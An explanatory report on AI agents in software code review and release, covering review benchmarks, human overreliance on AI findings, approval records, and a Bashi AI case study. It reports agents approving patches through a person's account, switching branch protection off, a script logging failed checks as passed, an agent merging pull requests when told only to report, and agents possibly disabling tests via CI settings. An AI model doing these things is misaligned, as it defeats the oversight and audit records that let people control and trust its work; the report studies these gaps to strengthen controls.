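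Yang and colleagues tried combining reviews on CRBugBench. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3 percent of the bugs. Three reviews by the same model, merged into one list by another agent, found 60.8 percent, and three reviews by different models found 59.8 percent. Both combinations cost more than $6 per patch. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more complete list raised its recall to almost 63 percent, at about $1.60 per patch. Using different models is a reasonable precaution for important code, but a project shouldn't count each model as an independent reviewer.

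### When a person sees the agent's findings first

In many projects, a person reviews the patch after an agent has commented on it. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested how such comments affect the person's review. They planted 48 issues in twelve small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The developers wrote a third of the reviews without any prior review and a third starting from a review by GPT-4. For the rest, they started from a list of every planted issue, which the researchers told them a machine had written.

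| | No machine review | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues of any kind reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that developers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time taken (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Reviewers' confidence, out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The developers kept 89 percent of GPT-4's findings. Its reviews contained an average of 42 percent of the planted issues, and the developers who started from them added few of the others, mostly commenting on lines that GPT-4 had already flagged. Without a machine review, different developers looked at different parts of the program. The extra issues in the GPT-4 group were mostly minor. The machine reviews also saved no time, because the developers had to read and check them, though the differences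 in time were not statistically significant.

A person who starts from an agent's list of findings isn't an independent second reviewer. The combined rate of 82.1 percent on CRBugBench comes from people who hadn't seen the agent's findings. If they had read its list first and looked no further, the combined rate would have been closer to the agent's own 71.9 percent.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI review only after the human reviewer has finished. But in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, developers generally preferred to get the AI review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. A summary helps someone who is new to the code, but developers who read it first can't know which bugs they would have found without it.

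GPT-4 was a much weaker reviewer than current agents. A better agent misses fewer bugs, so a person who copies its list does less harm, and copying did no harm when the list was complete. But the person then adds very little, and the project spends that person's time on a second review that mostly repeats the first.

### The case for ending routine human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that human review should end because agents can already serve every purpose of review at lower cost. An agent can consider the full files, the tests and the history of each function at once, and it doesn't get tired. Developers at large organizations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review. Monperrus argues that if agents write more code while people must still approve all of it, the queue will grow until reviewers approve patches because they look right and the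 tests pass. People would still make the decisions about high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable.

The CRBugBench results support much of this argument. They allow a comparison of how many of the 1,000 bugs would escape under three arrangements:

| Who reviews | Bugs that escape |
|---|---|
| People only | 500 |
| Claude Opus 5 only | 281 |
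| Both, without seeing each other's findings | 179 |

Replacing people with the agent would reduce the number of escaped bugs, but the 500 depends on how the researchers chose the bugs. A fairer question is how good human reviewers must be to beat the agent. Suppose people catch a share *h* of all bugs, and the agent misses 20.4 percent of those and 35.8 percent of the rest. The two let the same number through when

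1 − *h* = 0.204*h* + 0.358(1 − *h*)

which gives *h* ≈ 0.76. The agent alone is therefore better unless people catch more than about 76 percent of bugs. Formal inspections of both design and code caught 82 percent of the known errors at Aetna and about two thirds in IBM's own case, so a project where one colleague reads each patch probably falls short of 76 percent. On private code the agent's advantage may disappear. If its recall were 25.5 points lower for both kinds of bug, people would only have to catch about 46 percent to beat it.

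Keeping both agent and human review is better still. Dropping the human review would raise the number of escaped bugs by 57 percent, from 179 to 281. A company might accept this for a change to a help page, where the extra bugs would cost less than the reviewer's time. For a change to payment code, human review is probably worth the time.

An agent that replaces human approval also has to decide whether to accept a patch, which CRBugBench doesn't test. Claude Opus 5 averages about six findings per patch, so if every finding blocked the merge, nearly every patch would be rejected. Someone has to choose how serious a finding must be to block a patch, and nobody has measured how many good patches an agent would then reject.

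Data on what happens after agent reviews don't settle this question. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), a study of 3,109 pull requests, reports that 45 percent were merged when only agents had reviewed them, compared with 68 percent when only people had. Noisy agent reviews may have discouraged some authors, but maintainers may also have ignored patches they didn't want, leaving only an agent to comment on them.

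Monperrus acknowledges that an agent may silently approve a bug that its own model family tends to write. One proposed remedy is to require several agents, possibly based on different models, to agree before a merge. This would help, but the shared errors that Hossain and colleagues measured make it less effective than it would be if the agents erred independently. Monperrus also concedes that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a patch, and that no complete defense exists.

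Monperrus disagrees with Yang and colleagues mainly about which patches count as routine. Monperrus would let agents approve most features, bug fixes and updates. Yang and colleagues would skip human review only for narrow patches that can do little harm, and their data are a good reason not to treat bug fixes as routine.

### Code that no person reads

The security company StrongDM has gone further than Monperrus proposes. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) lists two of the company's rules, which are that people must not write code or review it. Willison (2026) calls this the "Dark Factory" level of AI use, after factories where robots can work with the lights off.

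People at StrongDM still decide what the software should do and which scenarios it must handle. Agents write the code and test it in those scenarios, using simulated copies of outside services such as the login provider Okta and the messaging service Slack. They revise the code until it behaves as specified.

Review agents that read code do much worse when the fault isn't visible in the changed lines, but a scenario tests the whole program, wherever the fault is. A scenario in which a new customer logs in would have exposed the frozen login page immediately. The time-limit patch would also have failed this scenario, however convincing its description was.

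But somebody has to think of scenarios such as the new customer. Like any tests, scenarios can miss bugs, so a patch that passes all of them may still be wrong. If the agents can read the scenarios, they can also fit the code to them, as repair tools did with their tests. The simulated Okta may also differ from the real one. To compare this method with code review, a company would need to count escaped defects in similar software built both ways. Benchmarks like CRBugBench can't provide this comparison because they only test reviews.

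Cost is not a good reason to skip agent review in such a factory. McCarthy suggests that a company should spend at least $1,000 a day on AI models for each engineer. That would pay for more than 330 reviews by Claude Opus 5 at $2.97 each.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that StrongDM's rules upset the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that regulators aren't prepared for this. If a fault exposes a customer's systems, the people who wrote the scenarios can explain what they asked for, but there may be nobody at the company who understands the code well enough to say why the fault happened.

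### Keeping people for intent and design

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents prepare each pull request, suggest a reviewer and examine the code. People would supervise the agents and make the main decisions, so that somebody is accountable and the team still understands its software.

There is some evidence that human reviewers and agents notice different things. On CRBugBench, human reviewers were better at catching faults that make code hard to maintain, while agents were better at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. Zhong and colleagues found that more than 95 percent of agents' comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects. Human reviewers made such comments too, but they also asked why a change was necessary, discussed tests and explained the project to each other.

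This proposal's weakness is that supervisors mostly see what the agents show them. Someone who approves patches from an agent's summary is in the same position as the developers who started from GPT-4's list, and may well become less attentive after hundreds of good summaries. Kamalı and colleagues list such overreliance among the problems they haven't solved.

A partial remedy is to have the human reviewer answer a question before seeing any agent's opinion. For a bug fix, the reviewer could read the customer's report and write down what the customer should be able to do after the fix, before opening the patch. For the frozen login page, "she sees her account page" is enough to reject the time limit. This check wouldn't reveal a subtle fault in 300 changed lines, but an agent is more likely to find that kind of fault anyway.

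## What an approval record proves

Asking a human reviewer to write down the expected result helps only if that person does the review. Agents can now submit approvals through people's accounts, and these look the same in the records as approvals people submit themselves. A company that requires human approval of every patch can therefore have an approval on each one and still not know how many patches a person considered.

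### Why organizations require a second person

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. In an accounts department, for example, one employee enters a payment and another releases it. An employee who wants to steal then has to recruit or fool a colleague, and the second employee may also catch mistakes, such as an extra zero.

Many software companies treat patches the same way. If a developer at the online shop could change the refund code and release it alone, they could divert a few cents of every refund, and nobody would have a reason to look at the code until the accounts failed to balance. Requiring a colleague's approval means the developer has to get those lines past another person. The rule deters some people even if the colleague reads quickly, because they can't be sure which patch will get a careful look.

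Customers may also ask for evidence of such controls, often a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data. *Who Approved This?* (Bashi, 2026) explains that the SOC 2 criterion for software changes is that a company authorizes, tests, approves and implements them in a controlled way. The criterion doesn't require approval by a second person, but a company can offer such approvals as evidence. The draft rules of SLSA, a framework for protecting software from tampering, are stricter and require two trusted people to agree on each change to a protected branch.

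### An account, a revision and a time

When someone approves a patch, GitHub records the account, the time, and the revision, which is one exact saved version of the code. Like any platform, it can't observe whether the person read the code.

The approved revision matters because a developer could get a harmless version approved and then add other lines. The time of approval matters because an approval given after the merge can't have influenced the decision to merge. A computer can easily record both correctly.

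An approval from a developer's account is now weaker evidence that the developer approved the patch. Colleagues have always been able to share a password, but most had little reason to. A coding agent often works through the login of the developer who started it. If the agent approves a patch written by one of the developer's colleagues, GitHub records an ordinary approval by the developer.

Projects enforce approval rules through branch protection. A branch is a separate line of work on the code, and developers usually build releases from the main branch. The platform blocks a patch from merging into a protected branch until the patch meets the rules, but an administrator can change the rules or switch them off.

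### Three engineers and 786 merges

Bashi AI, a London startup, builds software that reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts credit memos for lenders. Its engineering team is Adam Bashi, the technical lead, and two software engineers. While preparing for a SOC 2 audit in the fall of 2026, Adam Bashi found that the company's records could not show whether a person or an agent had approved a patch.

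Bashi ran many sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code at once. One session kept track of the work and merged patches, another reviewed the engineers' patches and submitted approvals, and others wrote code. All of these sessions used Bashi's GitHub account, which also had permission to change the branch protection. The engineers also had agents, which used the engineers' accounts.

The team merged 786 pull requests between July 21 and October 16, and Bashi links 657 of them to agents. Of these, 229 carried a marker left by an agent. The other 428 had no marker but came from the lead's account, and Bashi inferred that agents had opened them. Saved transcripts cover 342 of these 428 pull requests and show an agent opening 330 of them, which supports the inference.

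Under the company's rule, each merge needed an approval from an account other than the author's and a passing run of one required check. Bashi reviewed the platform's records to see whether the exact revision merged had met both conditions before each merge. The table excludes 63 routine updates by a bot.

| Period and destination | Merges | Met both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Until September 27, when administrators could mostly skip approval | 391 | 103 |
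| September 28 to October 2, when agents switched enforcement off for some merges | 59 | 41 |
| From October 3, into the main branch | 263 | 263 |
| From October 3, into other branches | 10 | 4 |

An auditor who looked only at the main branch from October 3 would find a perfect record.

### 71 approvals with an unknown decider

Of those 263 merges, 71 (27 percent) rested only on an approval that an agent had submitted through Bashi's account.

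| Account that approved | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | The lead's | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| The lead's only, used by an agent | An engineer's, with agent markers | 57 |
| The lead's only, used by an agent | An engineer's, without agent markers | 14 |

Bashi had set up the process this way, so the agents had not broken in or ignored the rule. One session read an engineer's patch, checked that the tests had passed on the current revision, and submitted an approval. Sometimes it was passing on Bashi's decision. At other times Bashi left the decision to a session instructed to look hard for faults. Bashi did not record which decisions had been left to a session.

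Nobody can therefore now identify who or what decided the 71 approvals, and it would be wrong to count them all as missing human decisions. Bashi may have considered most of them or only a few. The 57 merges with agent markers are the most troubling, because an agent helped write the patch and an agent submitted the approval, but the platform shows one person approving another's work. Forty-three of the 71 had reached production by October 16, so an auditor would probably have taken them for the technical lead's own approvals.

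It's also not certain that a human decision was behind each of the other 192 merges. Bashi had no transcripts from the engineers' computers and could only ask the engineers how they worked. One said that review agents read the patch, ran the tests and drafted the review, and that the engineer then checked the findings and final wording and decided whether to approve. This engineer answered 3 on a scale of 5 when asked whether they had read and understood every changed line of agents' patches, and the other answered 4.

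Engineers could hardly have read every line they approved. On days when an engineer approved anything, the median was 6.5 approvals. Bashi presents one patch with 922 changed lines as typical of a group of agent patches. At 300 lines an hour, reading it would take about three hours, and reading six like it would take about 18.

An approval record does not show whether the review was good or empty. On one agent-built patch that had passed CI, an engineer ran a test five times and it failed three times. The author fixed the problem before the merge. Both engineers said their reviews helped most when they tested a patch against something outside it, such as real data or extreme values, and added little when they only read the changed lines.

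This is a single case from a tiny company, with only two weeks of full enforcement, so the 27 percent figure doesn't show how common the practice is elsewhere. Bashi directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to record, wrote the paper with help from Claude, and manages the two engineers who answered the questions. The company can't release the transcripts, and no auditor has examined the evidence. But most of the findings reflect badly on Bashi, which makes them easier to believe. Any company whose agents use people's accounts can have the same gap in its records.

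Chung and Hassan had already noticed a related gap in 29,585 agent pull requests on public projects. According to Bashi, they pointed out that the logs show who carried out a merge but not who decided on it.

### Failed checks recorded as passed

On October 1, a merge script that the agents used recorded four patches as having passed CI when they had not. The team was handling a security problem and enforcement was off, so the script was the only remaining check. After a failed job was rerun, the script read a general summary of the checks instead of the result of the required check, and recorded a pass. Three of the patches had a completed CI run that failed, and the fourth had no run that started before the merge.

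The harm was probably small, since the failing test depended on the date and was failing on the main branch that day too. The false entries in the company's change log are more worrying. Agents helped write that log, and it would have seemed to confirm the mistake to anyone who checked the merges against it.

The agents had switched enforcement off themselves before merging and turned it back on right afterward, in one case within ten seconds. Most of these exceptions fell under an emergency procedure that the team had recorded, so they weren't secret. But agents made every change to the protection rules that Bashi found in the transcripts, because the account they used to approve patches could also suspend the approval rule. Of the 17 merges into main or production that lacked the required evidence that week, 13 got an approval afterward and 4 never did.

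Even when enforcement stays on, it may not cover every branch. On October 14, an agent had to combine eight linked pull requests. It merged seven of them into each other's working branches in 58 seconds, before the new checks on six of them had started. Branch protection didn't cover those branches, so the merges broke no rule. The combined patch changed 1,325 lines, and it got a fresh approval and a passing check before it entered the main branch. It is unknown whether the engineer reread all of it.

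On October 16, an engineer gave two other approvals, both for agent-built patches, on the condition that a figure that would otherwise pass as valid be fixed. The engineer wrote the condition in the text of the approvals, but GitHub counts an approval without interpreting its text, so both patches were merged through the lead's account with the condition unmet. The engineer later opened a separate pull request with the fix for one of them. A formal request for changes would have been the right way to set the condition, since GitHub's rules can block a merge on that.

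### Forty-five corrections and three mechanisms

In August, Bashi AI gave an agent a research task and explicitly told it to report its findings and take no action. The agent merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The team discovered the merges through a routine query, not through the agent's report.

The team wrote corrections after incidents like this and saved them in files for later sessions to read. Of 45 corrections from September 21 to October 8, only 3 had a mechanism that enforced the rule, 7 had partial enforcement, and 35 were just instructions. An AI model helped sort them and nobody repeated the sorting, so the exact split is uncertain, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much.

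At the online shop, "Don't merge payment code without asking" is an instruction, and an agent may misread it, never receive the file that contains it, or judge that some other goal matters more. If the agent's account lacks permission to merge payment code, the agent can't merge it in any of these cases. Written rules are still useful because nobody can build a mechanism for every preference, but a company shouldn't present them to an auditor as controls.

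### Agents with permission to approve

A company can also decide openly that an agent's approval is enough. In March 2026, Anthropic still ruled this out for its review agents, which could comment on patches but not approve them. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described approval as "still a human call". It also reported that only 16 percent of Anthropic's pull requests got substantive review comments before the company used these agents, which is a reason not to idealize the human approvals of the time.

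On September 1, GitHub began letting its review agent submit an approval that counts toward the number a project requires, according to *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default. Administrators can turn it on for a whole organization or a single repository, and can limit it to certain files. GitHub dismisses the agent's approval if someone adds new code afterward, as it would a person's.

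GitHub had announced a few days earlier that Copilot could also review pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent, which GitHub (2026) calls "Copilot cloud agent". One company's product might therefore write, review and approve a patch, unless a project's other rules prevent it. Bashi notes that GitHub doesn't count an approval from the person who asked its coding agent for the patch. This is odd, because a review agent from the same product isn't clearly more independent than that person.

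Another human approval has become optional. GitHub used to require a person to approve automated workflows on its coding agent's patches before they ran, since the workflows may have access to passwords or similar secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting to run them without that step. Skipping approval avoids the wait for a person to start the tests, but it also removes a check that protected the secrets as well as the code.

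By November, Anthropic had also changed its March position. Its *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file in which a project sets how many people must approve changes to each part of the code, and where Claude may approve them.

Anthropic's Claude Code team uses a classifier to estimate each patch's risk and decide whether it needs approval from two people, one or none (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. For most patches, the team wants at most one person involved, who can be the author. It has given up separation of duties between people for those patches and relies instead on automated review, gradual releases and quick reversals.

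From June to September, the number of merged patches more than doubled, and the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40 percent. This is encouraging, but if merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40 percent, the team would still have reversed 20 percent more patches in total. The share is also a poor measure of deliberate misuse, which separation of duties exists partly to prevent, because successful theft doesn't cause a visible failure.

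Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, told Willison in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026) that people at first reviewed everything. The team then gradually dropped human review for files where automated review was catching every issue. After an incident, it adds the patch responsible to a set of tests for the review agent. But the team could judge automated review only by the issues someone knew about, and people are less likely to learn of others once they stop reading a file. A code owner, the person responsible for a particular part of the code, still has to approve each change to critical parts, such as the standing instructions that Claude Code gives its model.

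Anthropic's customer guide *ai in the pr review loop* recommends a more traditional arrangement, in which a code owner has to approve a patch and the agents' findings neither count as approval nor block it.

When an agent approves a patch under its own name, the record at least identifies the approver correctly. A reader who sees that Copilot approved a patch can decide how much weight to give the approval, and can ask who allowed Copilot to approve that kind of change. The 71 approvals at Bashi AI may have followed equally careful reviews, but they are recorded under the wrong name.

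### Sign-off and disclosure in open source

Open-source projects often accept patches from strangers, so they can't control which accounts the contributors' agents use. Several have instead made a person responsible for each patch.

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, already required contributors to end each patch with a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's license. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line because only humans can legally make the certification. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. When an assistant finds and fixes a bug, it must say what it couldn't build or test, and it must never send anything itself.

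A sign-off establishes in advance who is responsible for a patch, which is often what a maintainer needs when the code breaks six months later. It doesn't prove that the person named in it read the patch. Because a sign-off is a line of text, an agent could also add one against the rules, and the maintainer might not notice.

Under the kernel's rules, as first released with Linux 7.0, contributors were also supposed to disclose AI help with an "Assisted-by" tag, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The tag named the AI tool and the model version. Developers were soon arguing about it, and Christian Brauner proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM" because he thought naming the model gave companies free advertising and gave maintainers little information. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, asked for opinions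 on this and said that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before accepting patches. In the same discussion, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested that the tag list what the model had done, such as design, code or tests. That would probably help a reviewer more than the model's name.

Another proposal on the Linux kernel mailing list was to drop the tag, on the grounds that the data were flawed and their purpose unclear. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected that it was already useful for many patches in the areas he looks after. Both sides have a point. A tag shows that the contributor used AI and was willing to admit it, but a missing tag shows almost nothing, because the contributor may have left it out or someone may have removed it.

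Apache DataFusion rejects agents' patches that lack human oversight, which its *contributor guide* describes as "meaningful, task-specific human supervision". Under an earlier wording, authors were expected to understand their patch's core ideas end to end and be able to defend the design in review.

Maintainers can test that kind of understanding, at least roughly. Lamb describes a patch full of long, obscure comments. He asked the author to read them and explain them in their own words, and after a few rounds the patch had shrunk from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. An author could paste the questions into an agent, but over several rounds of specific questions that would be harder to hide than a missing tag.

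Rules on AI use tend to focus on people who submit patches, but the person who approves a patch may rely on an agent just as much. The Autoware Foundation's *AI contribution policy*, written for a self-driving software project, also covers reviews and replies to reviews. It applies to long-time maintainers as well as newcomers, but exempts automation that the project has authorized.

### Four ways to strengthen the record

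A company has more control over who uses which account than an open-source project does. It can combine several remedies, each of which establishes a different fact about an approval.

| Remedy | What the record then shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts for agents | Which actions agents took through those accounts | Whether an agent also used a person's account |
| Only named people's approvals count | That a named person's account approved | Whether the person or an agent used it |
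| Approval tied to the exact revision | That the approved version is the one merged | Whether anybody read it |
| A decision record that agents can't write | That a person accepted the patch | How carefully the person considered it |

Even if agents have separate accounts, their approvals might still satisfy the rule, because a GitHub account with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews. Bashi suggests listing only people as code owners and requiring a code owner's approval. Agents could still write patches, comment and merge, but their approvals wouldn't count. Only people should be able to change the protection rules, since otherwise an agent could remove the requirement.

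Tying approvals to revisions is the easiest remedy to automate. The check that Bashi ran on past merges could run every night, and for each merge it asks two questions:

- Did an account other than the author's approve the final revision before the merge, without withdrawing the approval later?
- Did the latest run of the required check on that revision start and finish before the merge, and did it pass?

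The check needed only about a thousand automated queries for all 786 pull requests. From September 28 on, it found 24 merges that failed, including the four that the change log listed as passed. A company that tests patches after merging them would have to ask the second question at release.

This remedy also creates work of little value. From September 28, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals at Bashi AI because the code had changed after they were given. In 29 cases, the only changes came from updating the branch with main. One engineer described approving an unchanged patch again as "close to zero effort". Each such approval is harmless, but a reviewer who gives many of them gets used to approving without looking. It would help to show the reviewer what has changed since the last approval, or to state that nothing has.

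Two other settings close smaller gaps. One requires approval from someone other than the person who made the latest change, so a reviewer can't add lines to a patch and then approve them. The other, a merge queue, tests each patch together with the current main branch before merging, because two patches that work on their own can fail when combined.

The decision record is harder to get right. A note saying "the lead agreed to this" proves little if an agent wrote it, as the false entries in the change log showed. The record has to come from the person through a channel agents can't use, such as an account no agent can access. A company could also ask the person to confirm with a phone or a physical security key.

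Confirming each merge would probably not have slowed the team much, because the 71 merges were spread over two weeks, about five a day, and each confirmation would have taken Bashi a few minutes. Understanding each one well enough to decide would have taken far longer, and a busy lead might well confirm whatever the agent recommends. The company should therefore write down what an approval means. It might mean "I read every line", "I checked the agent's findings against real data" or only "I accept the risk". Each can be reasonable for some patches, but an auditor or a customer will assume the first unless told otherwise.

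Three days after the study ended, Bashi's agents were still using the lead's account, and the rule about the latest change was still off. Bashi planned to give the agents their own identity before the audit and to tell the auditor about the approvals the agents had submitted.

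## Releasing the patch and finding its faults

An approved patch can still fail when it is combined with other patches merged that day, or when customers use it with accounts and machines that differ from the testers'. Projects use merge queues, staged releases, monitoring and rollback to catch such faults or limit the harm. All four work better on faults that crash a program than on faults that let it keep running but produce wrong results.

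### Patches that fail together

Suppose one developer at the online shop renames the function that loads a customer's preferences, while another writes a new page that calls it by its old name. Each patch passes its tests against the current main branch, but once both are merged, the new page calls a function that no longer exists. A merge queue prevents this by lining up approved patches and testing each one on top of those ahead of it. The analytics company PostHog wants such a queue because patches that pass on their own increasingly break its main branch when combined, according to its *10,000 PRs a month is easy*.

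If the tests take 15 minutes and the queue handles one patch at a time, a project can merge at most 96 patches a day. Busy projects therefore test patches in batches, but a larger batch is more likely to contain a bad patch. If 1 percent of patches fail, a batch of ten passes 90 percent of the time and a batch of 100 only 37 percent. After a failure, the queue has to split the batch to find the patch responsible.

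A merge queue can't catch a fault that no test covers, and a patch can also change how the tests run. Soualhi and Suleiman studied agent patches from mid-2025 that changed both a program and its deployment infrastructure, such as CI settings. These made up only about 4.5 percent of agent patches, but between 43 and 56 percent of them were merged without outside review, in a median of under 31 minutes. An agent that couldn't make a test pass could change the settings so the test no longer ran, and the patch would then pass the queue. A project can prevent this by requiring a code owner's approval for changes to the settings files.

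### A few customers first

In a staged release, operations staff give the new version to a small group of users, compare the group's results with everyone else's, and expand the release if they see no problem. If they see one, they roll back to the previous version.

A bug like the frozen login page is easier to detect when the first group is larger. Suppose the shop has 10,000 login attempts an hour. New customers, whom the bug affects, make 2 percent of them, and another 2 percent normally fail for reasons such as a forgotten password. If 1 percent of customers get the new version, the staff see about 100 attempts an hour, with the usual two failures and two more from the bug. Even without the bug, four or more failures would occur in about 14 percent of hours, so the staff would probably wait for more data. If 10 percent of customers get it, the bug adds 20 failures to the usual 20, which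 the staff would easily notice.

The staff also have to choose a measurement that would reveal the fault. In this case the server sends an empty reply, as programmed, and records no error, so a chart of server errors would stay flat while every new customer was locked out. The shop would need to count how many customers reach their account page after clicking the button.

Many companies release software to their own employees first. This is an easy way to find crashes, but the shop's employees have had accounts for years, so none of them would see the freeze. Rare faults can also get through. A fault that affects one login in 10,000 has a 61 percent chance of not occurring in the first 5,000 logins. A fault in the monthly billing won't show up until billing runs, however many customers have the new version.

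### What a rollback can't restore

Suppose a patch to an online shop's checkout page drops the apartment number whenever a customer saves an address. Pages still load and orders still go through, so the company learns of the fault only a week later, when parcels start coming back. Rolling back the patch stops further damage but doesn't recover the missing apartment numbers. The staff could restore last week's backup of the database, but they would lose a week of new orders unless they merged the backup with the current data by hand.

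| Fault | Would a staged release reveal it? | Would a rollback repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| The page crashes for many customers | Yes, usually within minutes | Yes |
| The page becomes slower | Yes, if someone measures speed | Yes |
| The program silently saves wrong data | Rarely, unless someone compares the data with another record | Only for future data |
| One customer can read another's orders | Rarely, because the page works normally for honest users | It closes the hole but can't recover what someone has copied |
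| The program sends money or email by mistake | Perhaps, if the amounts are unusual | No |

Some patches make rollback impossible. If a patch deletes a column from the database, the old version of the program may no longer run. Careful teams split such a change into several releases. They add a replacement column, have the program write to both for a while, and delete the old one only when nothing uses it. A reviewer can check for changes that prevent rollback before the merge, which is probably the last convenient time.

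### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On July 19, 2024, it sent customers a faulty file that crashed millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024). Microsoft estimated the number at 8.5 million.

The file contained data about attacks to look for, not new program code, and CrowdStrike sent such files to all customers quickly so that they could respond to new threats. The rules in this type of file could refer to 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier files allowed any 21st value, so the program never had to read it. The July file required a particular value, so the program tried to read the 21st, went past the end of its list, and crashed Windows.

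CrowdStrike's automated validator passed the file. CrowdStrike blamed a bug in the validator and said that it had also relied on tests from March and on its previous successful releases. The validator wrongly assumed that the program would supply all 21 values, so it could not catch the same mistake in the file. The four earlier releases were weak evidence because none of them had used the 21st value. Installing the file on a few ordinary Windows computers would probably have revealed the crash.

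CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected machines that hadn't received it yet, but many machines that had already crashed couldn't stay running long enough to download a replacement, so people had to repair them by hand. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99 percent of its Windows installations were back online by July 29, ten days after the update.

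If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 percent of machines first and then stopped, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. It adopted this approach afterward. The news site The Stack quotes CrowdStrike's plan to test new files on a small group, release them to wider and wider groups, and roll them back if problems appear. Customers also got more control over when they receive such files.

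### How often human fixes fail

Developers sometimes release a fix that is itself wrong. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) studied fixes in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system that had been in development for 12 years. They sampled fixes for bugs found after release, then looked for later patches that corrected those fixes.

Between 14.8 and 24.4 percent of the fixes were incorrect, depending on the system. These are minimums, because a wrong fix counted only if someone had noticed it. About 43 percent of the incorrect fixes led to crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems. Concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of tasks that run at the same time, were the hardest to fix, and developers got 39 percent of those fixes wrong.

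In 27 percent of the incorrect fixes, the developer had never worked on the affected files. This fits reviewers' complaints about struggling with unfamiliar code, but the evidence would be stronger if we also had the percentage for correct fixes. Operating systems are unusually difficult to repair, so developers of an online shop may make fewer incorrect fixes.

Reopened bug reports give another estimate. *Studying re-opened bugs in open source software* (Shihab, Ihara and colleagues, 2013) found that about 6 percent of the bugs examined in Apache, 16 percent in Eclipse and 26 percent in OpenOffice were reopened. A reopened report doesn't always mean a bad fix. For example, a maintainer may have closed it because they couldn't reproduce the bug, and a user may then have supplied better steps. Reopened reports also miss some bad fixes, because when a fix breaks something else, users will usually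 file a new report instead of reopening the old one.

### Finding the change responsible

When a fault appears after release, developers want to find and reverse the change that caused it. If they can reproduce the fault, they can use bisection. They test a version halfway between one that works and a later one that has the fault, discard the half of the changes that can't contain the cause, and repeat. Finding one change among 1,000 takes about ten tests, and doubling the number of changes adds one more test.

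Bisection depends on a reliable test. If each result is right 95 percent of the time, all ten results in a ten-test search are right only about 60 percent of the time. One wrong result sends the search into the wrong half of the remaining history. Some old versions also fail to build, so developers can't test them.

Researchers who study thousands of bugs can't reproduce each one, so they usually rely on SZZ, the method behind CRBugBench. SZZ looks up who last changed the lines that a fix edits. It works badly for the frozen login page because the correct fix adds a check for an empty reply and may not change any existing lines, leaving nothing to look up. If a fix also tidies unrelated lines, SZZ attributes the bug to whoever last changed those lines too.

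Sometimes a fault has more than one cause. The shop's server had probably sent empty replies for years, but they did no harm until a developer made the login page wait for the preferences. Most people would blame the developer's change, because reversing it removes the fault, but it would be reasonable to fix either the server or the login page.

### Follow-up fixes to agents' patches

The noise in tracing matters when researchers compare agents with people. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, dealt with it by checking whether each later fix corrected the earlier patch. They took merged patches by agents and people from GitHub projects with at least 500 stars. For each patch, they collected later patches that were labeled as fixes, changed at least one of the same files, and were merged within 30 days. They ignored files that nearly every patch changes, such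 as release notes.

Two of the researchers labeled a sample of these pairs, and Claude Opus 4.8 classified the rest using the descriptions and code changes. In a later manual check, 90 percent of the model's "direct fix" labels were correct.

| January to June 2025 | Agent patches | Human patches |
|---|---|---|
| Merged patches followed for 30 days | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| Followed by a fix that changed the same file | 20.9% | 14.7% |
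| Followed by a fix that corrected the patch itself | 3.7% | 2.3% |

More than four fifths of the fixes in the agents' second row turned out to be unrelated to faults in the patches, so a study that counted them all would have greatly overstated how often the patches were faulty.

Within the 218 projects that had patches from both groups, an agent's patch had 1.62 times the odds of needing a confirmed fix (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The gap is probably real but could be quite small. Half of the fixes arrived within a week.

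The comparison controls for the project and the period, but not for the task. If developers gave agents more new features and kept more documentation for themselves, the agents' patches would need more fixes even if agents and developers were equally good. The amount of work in a patch also seems to matter a lot. Among agent patches in the same project, one with ten times as many commits, or saved steps, had about six times the odds of a later fix. But earlier research found that agents' patches tend to be smaller than people's, which should have helped the agents in this comparison.

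People may also notice faults in agents' patches sooner than in people's patches. A developer who works with an agent all day might see a problem an hour after merging its patch and ask for a correction, while a colleague's mistake might stay hidden for three months, too late to be counted. These agents also date from the first half of 2025, and current ones are much better.

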